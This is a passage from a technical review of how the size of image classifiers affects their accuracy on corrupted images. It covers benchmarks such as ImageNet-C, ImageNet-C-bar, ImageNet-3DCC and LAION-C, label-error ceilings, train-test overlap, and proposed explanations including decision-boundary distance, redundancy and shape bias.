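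ConvNeXt's slope of zero comes from the survey listing identical scores for the two sizes, which may be a copying mistake. The versions trained only on ImageNet-1k have a slope of about 2.0 from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L, after a rough conversion from mCE to accuracy. The same conversion gives He and colleagues' masked autoencoders a slope of 2.1 from ViT-B to ViT-L and 4.0 from ViT-L to ViT-H. All three autoencoders were trained only on ImageNet-1k, so extra images can't explain these slopes. Their training method may matter, since BEiTv2 also learns by filling in hidden patches and also has an unusually steep slope.

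### When clean accuracy approaches its ceiling

Many of the steep slopes occur between 85% and 88% clean accuracy, where errors in the test labels can distort the comparison. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but some labels are wrong and some photographs show objects from several classes. A model gets no credit for correctly naming an object other than the labelled one, so even a perfect classifier would score less than 100%.

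Suppose this happens with 9% of the photographs, and that a model's answers on them are always marked wrong. Its measured accuracy is then 91% of its true accuracy, on clean and corrupted photographs alike. In both pairs of hypothetical networks in the table, the true accuracies follow a probit slope of exactly 1.5.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| True clean accuracy | 80% → 85% | 95% → 97% |
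| True corruption accuracy | 45.0% → 56.6% | 75.0% → 84.8% |
| Measured clean accuracy | 72.8% → 77.4% | 86.5% → 88.3% |
| Measured corruption accuracy | 41.0% → 51.5% | 68.3% → 77.2% |
| Measured slope | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The label errors inflate both slopes, but the second much more. Near the 91% ceiling, a real improvement barely changes measured clean accuracy, while corruption accuracy can still rise substantially. Extending the weaker pair's slope to the stronger pair would predict a corruption accuracy of 73.8% for the better network. That network scores 77.2%, so it would appear to beat the trend by more than three points even though the true relationship never changed.

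That is about as large as most of the gains in the family table. The 9% is an assumption, and real models may learn some of the labellers' habits and be marked correct for predicting a wrong label. But the ceiling could account for much of the surplus in BEiTv2 and in the transformers pretrained on captioned images. It explains the surplus in ResNeXt less well, since ResNeXt's clean accuracy is only about 80%.

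The distortion grows as models improve. The slope for DINOv2's last increase in size is roughly 9 because clean accuracy changes so little, and rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere between 6 and 19. When two models tie exactly on clean images, as ViT-e and ViT-22B do after fine-tuning, the slope has no finite value, and any difference on altered images counts as effective robustness. More accurate labels might separate the two models on clean images and remove some of that apparent advantage.

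Label errors cannot explain the differences between networks with equal clean accuracy, because they limit those networks' accuracy equally. Without these errors, BEiTv2-B would still be almost nine points more accurate on corrupted images than a ViT-L/14 with 3.5 times as many parameters.

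## Do the gains hold for corruptions absent from the training data?

ImageNet-C is meant to test classifiers on corruptions that were absent from training, but training images collected from the web may already contain similar ones, and some training methods add distortions that resemble those in the benchmark. The low mCE of the largest networks may therefore partly reflect training on similar corruptions.

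Larger networks keep nearly all of their advantage on two benchmarks with different corruptions. The gain from size is smaller on LAION-C, a benchmark designed to use corruptions absent even from web training data, but that result comes from only one pair of networks.

### How exposure lowers corruption error

A network can benefit from training distortions that only look like the test corruption. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of distortion each and tested them on motion blur. Geometric distortions such as shifts helped considerably, but colour changes did not help. The training method overlays distorted copies of a picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

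To measure such resemblance, they described each distortion t by its average effect on the last hidden layer h of a network:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The distance between a training recipe and a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average f and the f of the nearest of 100,000 distortions sampled from the recipe. Across 512 recipes, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

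They used the nearest distortion because a few relevant examples can be enough to keep error low. When they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. If the same holds for image collections from the web, a small share of noisy photographs could be enough to keep error on noise low.

Exposure to corruptions during training doesn't guarantee robustness, though. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared eight sets of pretrained weights for ViT-B/16 and found that the web-trained CLIP versions tended to fall in the ranking under Gaussian noise. The main cause was the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network, and using different constants made the CLIP networks more robust. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues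 (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust, although such edits are common online.

### Training distortions that overlap with the test

The best-known case of overlap is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. A teacher network labels images from JFT, and a student of equal or greater size trains on distorted versions of them with parts of its network randomly disabled. The student then becomes the next teacher. With 224-pixel images, the method lowered the mCE of the 480-million-parameter EfficientNet-L2 from 47.5 to 30.0.

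According to a footnote in the paper, the training distortions overlap slightly with ImageNet-C. They include changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, and the first two are also ImageNet-C corruptions. The footnote also lists brightness and contrast changes as part of the training of Facebook's Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101.

The direct overlap is too small to explain the whole gain. If EfficientNet-L2's initial corruption error on brightness and contrast equaled its average of 47.5, eliminating that error would lower its mCE by only about 6 points (2/15 × 47.5), compared with the actual drop of 17.5. Indirect resemblance, such as between sharpening and blur, could explain more of the drop.

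ConvNeXt-XL, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, has an mCE of 38.8, but a public leaderboard flags that score for overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions. The overlap makes it hard to compare ConvNeXt-XL with networks trained without such augmentations. It matters less when comparing ConvNeXt models of different sizes, because they share most of their training recipe. It would distort that comparison only if larger networks learned more from the overlapping augmentations.

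### ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to dissimilar corruptions. They made 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, then kept the 10 that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C in their feature space. These include checkerboards, sparkles, single-frequency waves and ripples like light through water. They chose severities at which an ordinary ResNet-50 makes about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, so a higher error on the new set suggests that a model's gains transfer poorly, not that the images are harder.

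| Network | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50, patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Training with noise patches lowers ResNet-50's error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. DeepAugment and AugMix together lower it by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 on the new set. Noisy Student's gain over an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 falls from 3.6 points to 1.2, though small differences between single networks are uncertain.

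The Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 leads the ordinary ResNet-50 by 20.0 points on ImageNet-C and by 18.5 points on corruptions outside it. The lead comes from both a larger network and more data, and it doesn't seem to depend heavily on ImageNet-C's particular corruptions.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, aimed for realism instead. ImageNet-C ignores the distance between the camera and each object, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Their fog follows the formula

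I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

where R is the clear picture, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object at pixel x, and β is the fog's density. ImageNet has no distance measurements, so a separate network estimates them. Other corruptions in the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, include out-of-focus backgrounds, camera flash, low-light noise and video compression.

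Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their focus blur by comparing it with the output of commercial effects software. A network's errors under the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. They also found that ImageNet-3DCC ranks classifiers in broadly the same order as ImageNet-C.

The corruptions in both benchmarks may also appear in web pictures. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C, not from those found on the web, and real photographs often have the flaws that Kar and colleagues imitate.

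### Size series on the three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues report scores on all three benchmarks for the 13 families whose largest member has more than 100 million parameters. In every family, the largest network has a lower mCE than the smallest on each benchmark.

The table below omits two of the 13, BiT and ResNeXt. The smallest BiT network's ImageNet-3DCC error conflicts with its listed accuracy. The larger ResNeXt's parameter count, 126.89 million, matches that of Wide ResNet-101 in PyTorch's catalogue, so the ResNeXt pair may mix two designs.

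| Smallest and largest network | Pretraining before ImageNet-1k | mCE drop, ImageNet-C | mCE drop, ImageNet-C-bar | mCE drop, ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO-D3 → D5 | None | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| MViTv2-B → L | None | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| MaxViT-S → L | None | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 22.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| Swin-S → L | ImageNet-21k | 8.8 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| BEiTv2-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
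| ConvNeXt-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 → H/14 | LAION-2B | 10.5 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 → H/14 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 10.2 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | WIT-400M | 12.0 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/14 | WIT-400M and ImageNet-12k | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| **Mean** | | **8.5** | **9.7** | **7.9** |

The mean drop in corruption error is 14% larger on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and 8% smaller on ImageNet-3DCC. Each row compares the same two networks on all three benchmarks, so the gains per doubling of parameters differ by the same proportions. At every intermediate step in these 11 families, the larger network does better on all three benchmarks.

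The four families pretrained on captioned web images gain more from size on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, 14.0 points on average against 11.1. They should gain less on ImageNet-C-bar if exposure to ImageNet-C's corruptions in training explained most of the gain. Of the three families trained only on ImageNet-1k, VOLO and MViTv2 gain less on ImageNet-C-bar. MaxViT gains more, but the difference may come from a misprint, because MaxViT-L's mCE on ImageNet-C-bar is about two points lower than its listed accuracy would suggest.

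The ranking of small networks is less stable across benchmarks. From CoAtNet-nano to CoAtNet-0, mCE falls by 2.0 points on ImageNet-C-bar but rises by 4.8 on ImageNet-3DCC. The larger ResNets in *CNS-Bench* also did no better than the smaller ones on generated weather and art styles.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP in specialised fields, using corruptions that GPT-4o chose from a fixed list to suit each field. Larger transformers were the most robust overall, and a version of ViT-L/14 led consistently across fields.

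### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C can no longer test how web-trained models handle unfamiliar pictures. They searched the LAION collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. Recent models also score so well on ImageNet-C that it separates them poorly.

Their replacement uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even online:

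- **Mosaic:** small photographs with matching average colours replace the tiles of the picture.
- **Glitched:** parts of the picture and its colour channels shift sideways.
- **Vertical lines:** short coloured strokes redraw the picture.
- **Geometric shapes:** between 150 and 1,000 circles, squares and stars cover the picture.
- **Stickers:** between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it.
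- **Luminance checkerboard:** brightness changes sharply between neighbouring squares.

Each distortion has five strengths, from almost harmless to so strong that either people or a ViT-B can only guess. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and bottle. With 273 pictures per category, the benchmark contains 131,040 distorted images.

Li and colleagues checked how unusual these images are in two further ways. Models scored lower on them than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, and their scores varied more. The team also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections after a network converts them into features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new benchmark and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

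This evidence supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because severe damage alone could lower scores and increase the distance. At the highest strength, stickers cover 92% of the object. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, though they are probably much rarer than blurred photographs.

The distorted images still contain enough information to classify most of them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-H on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. They used this result only to estimate the achievable accuracy, since the distortions were no longer absent from the training data.

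The full study covers 58 vision models. In a laboratory test, 19 people viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose a category. The table shows selected results.

| Model or observer | Parameters (millions) | Training before ImageNet-1k | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G/14 | about 1,000 | 30 million pictures and ImageNet-22k | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | about 300 | 38 million pictures and ImageNet-22k | 90.1 | 66.8 |
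| ViT-L/14 | 304 | WIT-400M and ImageNet-12k | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | about 850 | LAION-2B | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| BEiTv2-L | 304 | None | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| BEiTv2-B | 87 | None | 85.6 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12k | 85.4 | 36.4 |
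| ResNet-50 | 26 | None | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | – | – | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | – | – | – | 50.2 |
| Best human on each distortion | – | – | – | 55.2 |
| Average human | – | – | – | 47.0 |

EVA-G beat the best human scores by about 12 points overall, but people did slightly better than the best model on mosaics and glitched pictures. Models did far better than people on shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. Li and colleagues suspect that models use traces of the background when stickers or shapes hide the object, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model recognised the object itself.

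The new ranking still resembles the old one. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that both benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 83% of the time.

### What LAION-C shows about size

BEiTv2 provides the only clean comparison of sizes in the published scores, because its two versions share a design, patch size, image size and training method. The larger one does better on all six distortions, and its average accuracy is 5.5 points higher. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark so that a difference of 3 points would be statistically significant.

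Moving from BEiTv2-B to the larger BEiTv2-L reduces errors proportionally less on LAION-C than on the other benchmarks. BEiTv2-L makes 10% fewer errors than BEiTv2-B on LAION-C, while its mCE is 24% lower on ImageNet-C, 25% lower on ImageNet-C-bar and 20% lower on ImageNet-3DCC.

Part of the difference may come from images that neither network can classify. The fine-tuned ViT-H still misclassified about 12% of LAION-C. If those errors are unavoidable, BEiTv2-L makes about 12% fewer of the avoidable errors, which is only about half its advantage on ImageNet-C. This comparison is approximate because LAION-C uses a 16-category task and the two studies may have used different versions of BEiTv2.

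Other pairs in the table suggest larger or smaller effects, but they differ in more than size. ViT-H/14 beats ViT-B/32 by 20.9 points after pretraining on the same collections, but it also divides each image into four times as many patches. ConvNeXt-XXL beats ConvNeXt-B by 12.5 points, but the two models were fine-tuned with different recipes. ViT-H/14 does no better than ViT-L/14, which has half as many parameters and was trained on different images.

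Web pretraining doesn't guarantee a high score either. ViT-B/16, BEiTv2-B and ViT-B/32 have nearly the same size and clean accuracy, but ViT-B/32, the one pretrained on LAION-2B, scores lowest. Its larger patches may be partly responsible.

### Is exposure a legitimate route to robustness?

For someone choosing a classifier for a camera, it may not be a problem if the training data included the corruptions used in the test. A network that learned from web pictures to recognise objects through fog can still be useful in fog. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) found that results on synthetic corruptions correlate with results on naturally blurred photographs, so training on synthetic corruptions could help with natural blur.

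Training on some corruptions can also help with others, but the benefit has limits. Rusak, Schott and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on Gaussian and speckle noise improved its results on other ImageNet-C corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested a related method that trains on noise designed to cause as many errors as possible. It lowered error by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 3.8 on ImageNet-C-bar.

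The defence is weaker for a system that may encounter unanticipated faults, such as an unusual sensor defect. A low mCE achieved by training on corruptions like those in the test gives little assurance that a network will handle such faults, however large it is.

To test the role of exposure directly, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP after removing LAION pictures that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet training picture did. Accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

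Their tests used sketches, artistic renditions and unusual photographs, not noise or blur, and they retrained only one size of network, ViT-B/32. Repeating the experiment at several network sizes, with corrupted pictures removed from the training data, would show how much of the gain from size depends on exposure to such pictures. None of the size comparisons on these benchmarks controls the training data this way.

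## Why would a larger network tolerate corruption better?

If a larger network is simply a better classifier, its accuracy on corrupted images should improve only as much as its clean accuracy predicts. Other explanations predict a larger improvement, because the network has spare copies of useful features or relies more on the shapes of objects. The mathematical results mostly suggest that corrupted accuracy follows clean accuracy. The evidence for spare copies is indirect, and the most direct test of the shape explanation counts against it.

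| Explanation | Predicted movement as networks grow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures lie farther from the nearest error | Along the trend, if clean accuracy rises in step | Holds roughly for noise, less well for fog and contrast |
| The geometry of the data fixes a line | Along the trend, except for some kinds of noise | Proof for a simple model, partly supported by experiments |
| Spare parameters reduce error | Along the trend | Proof for a model far simpler than a real classifier |
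| Redundant features average out the damage | Above the trend | Indirect |
| Shape replaces texture | Above the trend | Training networks to use shape did not reliably help |

### Distance to the nearest error

A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, which gives 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 picture. A correctly classified picture lies some distance from the nearest point that the network misclassifies. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) linked that distance to the network's error rate in Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value.

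In a linear classifier the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the space has. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are misclassified, the distance to the boundary is

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. The noisy copies typically lie 5.54 from the original (0.1 × √3,072), more than 20 times as far. Most are still classified correctly because nearly all of the noise points in other directions.

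Rearranging the formula gives μ = Φ(−d/σ), which shows how much a network would gain by doubling the distance:

| Noise level, σ | Error rate at distance 0.23 | Error rate at distance 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 12% |

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 networks and on Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet network. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one example, Inception v3 labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one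 at 0.189. A broader search found a different wrong answer at 0.024, so the formula can be far off for a single picture.

Distance explains tolerance of noise better than tolerance of corruption in general. Training Inception v3 on noisy images raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% under fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under contrast changes. Even the gain on noise shrank from 27.2 points to 3.7 on the compressed ImageNet-C files.

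Ford and colleagues did not compare networks of different sizes, so their results don't show that the distance increases with size. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) examined a related property in WideResNets, a family of wide convolutional networks. Networks whose high-confidence regions extended in more dimensions were more accurate under Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10-C, but this is only a correlation.

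If a larger network moves its boundaries away from pictures, some clean pictures that were on the wrong side will end up on the right one, so clean and corruption accuracy will rise together. Whether the two follow a single line depends on how the distance to the boundary varies from picture to picture.

### A trend line from the geometry of the data

Miller and colleagues proved that a straight trend follows from a simple model of the data. The model has two categories, and the examples of each form a round, bell-shaped cloud in a space of many dimensions. A linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The corruption multiplies the distance between their centres by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. If the classifier's training data holds no information about that direction, then

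Φ⁻¹(corruption accuracy) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

The random push has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% clean accuracy scores about 76% on corrupted data, and one with 97.7% clean accuracy scores about 92%. The formula does not include the classifier's size, so a larger classifier can do better on corrupted data only by doing better on clean data.

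The relation can fail when the clouds are not round. Let m be the average distance of the examples from the boundary, with distances for misclassified examples counted as negative, and let s be the standard deviation of those distances. Clean accuracy is then Φ(m/s). Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction lowers it to Φ(m/√(s² + σ²)). In a round cloud, s is the same for every boundary, so all classifiers fall on the same line. Real pictures vary much more in broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail, so s depends on which patterns a classifier uses.

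The table compares two hypothetical classifiers with equal clean accuracy:

| | Uses patterns that vary a lot | Uses patterns that vary little |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, m | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spread of distances, s | 1 | 0.25 |
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy with equal noise in every direction, σ = 0.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Accuracy with noise shaped like the data, at a quarter of its variance | 81% | 81% |

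Equal noise in every direction swamps the patterns that vary little, while noise that varies in the same way as the data affects both classifiers equally. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which the trend was much tighter for noise that matched the correlations in the pictures. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, a larger network could fall above or below the trend, depending on which patterns it uses.

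The proof also fails if the training data contains information about the corruption. A model of any size could therefore rise above the line if it was pretrained on web pictures that include blurred and noisy ones. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet moved networks along the existing line for CIFAR-10 and satellite photographs, but put them on a different line for pictures from wildlife cameras.

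The model explains why the trend is straight better than it explains the slope. In the model, any corruption that lowers accuracy gives a slope below 1, but the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet networks has a slope of 1.54. Close agreement would be surprising, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and the model has two.

### More parameters than training examples

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a different model, a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights. The model's size is the number of hidden units, which are called random features.

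The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. The network learns to predict a linear function of the input from training examples whose target values include noise, and its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the right answer. The numbers of training examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow towards infinity in fixed proportions, which makes an exact formula for the error possible.

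Under covariate shift, the test inputs have different statistics from the training inputs, but the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same. A shift is hard if it puts more of the variation into directions that varied little during training.

Error peaks when there are about as many hidden units as training examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that adding hidden units beyond that point never increases the error, with or without a shift. The extra error caused by a hard shift doesn't increase either, and usually shrinks. The proofs assume that training doesn't penalize large weights and that test inputs have the same overall scale as training inputs.

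They describe the smaller gap as greater robustness, but it is not effective robustness. In the same setting, they proved that

shifted error = E₀ + k·(ordinary error)

where E₀ and k do not depend on the number of hidden units, and k is at least 1 for a hard shift. Suppose k is 1.5 and E₀ is 0.1. If a larger model lowers ordinary error from 0.4 to 0.2, shifted error falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the gap narrows from 0.3 to 0.2. The larger model is still on the same line.

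Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this prediction with real ImageNet classifiers. The slope was above 1 for greyscale pictures, a hard shift, and below 1 for pictures whose labels people agreed on, an easy one. The comparison is encouraging, but it tests only the slope, not the effect of adding parameters.

The theory's setting differs greatly from that of real classifiers, which train their hidden layers and choose categories instead of predicting a number. The theory also recalculates the right answer from the shifted input, whereas adding noise to a photograph of a toucan doesn't change its correct label. If the test inputs have a different scale, as they might under a change in contrast, adding hidden units can increase the error. Tuning the penalty on large weights removed that problem in the example the researchers tested.

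The prediction that spare parameters do no harm also fails for some real networks, such as the early vision transformers that got worse with size when trained only on ImageNet-1k.

### Redundant features

Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that large networks are more stable on corrupted images because they have "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity". They inferred this from their DenseNet and ResNeXt results and did not measure redundancy.

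Redundancy could help by averaging out errors. Suppose k features detect the same thing, a corruption adds an error of typical size e to each, and the errors of any two features have correlation r. The error in their average then has a typical size of

e·√(r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging 16 features cuts the error to 25% of its original size if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 73% if the correlation is 0.5 and to 98% if it is 0.95. Averaging exact copies doesn't reduce the error at all. Features in one network all respond to the same damaged pixels, so their errors may be strongly correlated.

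If averaging helps more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, larger networks should rise above the trend. The two families behind the conjecture, ResNeXt and DenseNet, gave opposite results. The larger ResNeXt gained effective robustness relative to the line fitted to 24 networks, but DenseNet lost some as it grew.

Wider networks don't always become much more redundant. *Frivolous Units* (2019) compared two groups of networks that differed only in how their starting weights were chosen. As the networks grew wider, the correlation between units rose sharply in one group and only slightly in the other. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) found that a ResNet-50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, was still too narrow to encode all the relevant ImageNet features redundantly. The DenseNets and ResNeXts on which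 the conjecture is based have much narrower last hidden layers.

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) gives the conjecture some support. Wide networks with ordinary training had more near-duplicate features than thin ones, and among adversarially trained networks, more duplication was associated with greater robustness. But that result is also a correlation, and adversarial training could cause both the duplication and the robustness.

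An experiment in *Suppress and Diversify* suggests that the kind of feature matters as well as the number. The researchers ranked the features in the first stage of a trained ResNet-18 by how much each changed under a corruption. They kept either the more stable half or the less stable half, set the rest to zero, and trained a new linear classifier on clean images. Accuracy fell less under corruption with the more stable half, although both versions kept the same number of features.

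Their training method builds on this result. It keeps the most stable features and replaces the others with altered copies of them, for instance by flipping their weights. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 without adding parameters, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The network therefore handles corrupted pictures better than the trend with clean accuracy predicts. Because the method both selects and copies features, the result doesn't show that redundancy caused the improvement.

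### Shape instead of texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks seem to rely on texture, such as fur or feathers. Noise and blur can destroy fine texture but leave outlines visible. A network that relied more on shape might therefore lose less accuracy under corruption than its clean accuracy predicts.

Researchers usually measure a network's shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Most models score 20 to 30%, and people score 96%. Google's ViT-22B reached 87% after fine-tuning on 384-pixel pictures, a record for a vision model at the time.

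ViT-22B also has one of the lowest error rates on ImageNet-C, but its shape bias may not be the cause. It has more parameters, more training images and higher clean accuracy than most other models, and any of these could increase both shape bias and corruption accuracy. A better test would change shape bias while keeping the network and its clean accuracy the same.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues came close to that test in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using ordinary photographs, edge maps that show only outlines, or pictures restyled to look like paintings. All the networks reached about 87% clean accuracy. The table shows how they classified 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and how accurate they were on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

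| Training pictures, in addition to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

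Training with edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered corruption accuracy by 2.7 points. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias, after the one trained only on ordinary photographs. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Their main experiment used small networks and few categories, but they found similar results with 200 categories and with larger networks, including ResNet-50.

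Larger comparisons at a fixed network size had similar results. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Among those trained without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with robustness, which they measured on ImageNet-C and two other datasets. Across all 48, networks with more shape bias tended to have lower clean accuracy. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) tested 39 kinds of data augmentation on ResNet-50 and found no causal link between shape bias and robustness, though the two sometimes rose together.

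More training data doesn't guarantee a higher shape bias either. Gavrikov and Keuper found a score of 21% for both an ordinary ResNet-50 and one pretrained on 100 million extra pictures. ViT-22B's high score must therefore depend on something besides the number of pictures, but we can't tell from one model whether that is its size, its design or the content of its training data.

The test may also be misleading. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that its pictures spread the conflicting texture across the background as well as the object, which favours texture answers. They removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. With a modern training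 recipe, the same design kept 62% after shuffling, compared with 76% for people. Training can therefore change which features a network relies on even if its size stays the same.

A network may also contain useful features that it barely uses. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used blurred pictures to retrain only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers. Its accuracy on blurred test pictures rose from 43% to 77%, although the filters that detect features had not changed. Larger networks might tolerate corruption better because they give such features more weight, but testing that would require repeating the experiment on networks of several sizes.
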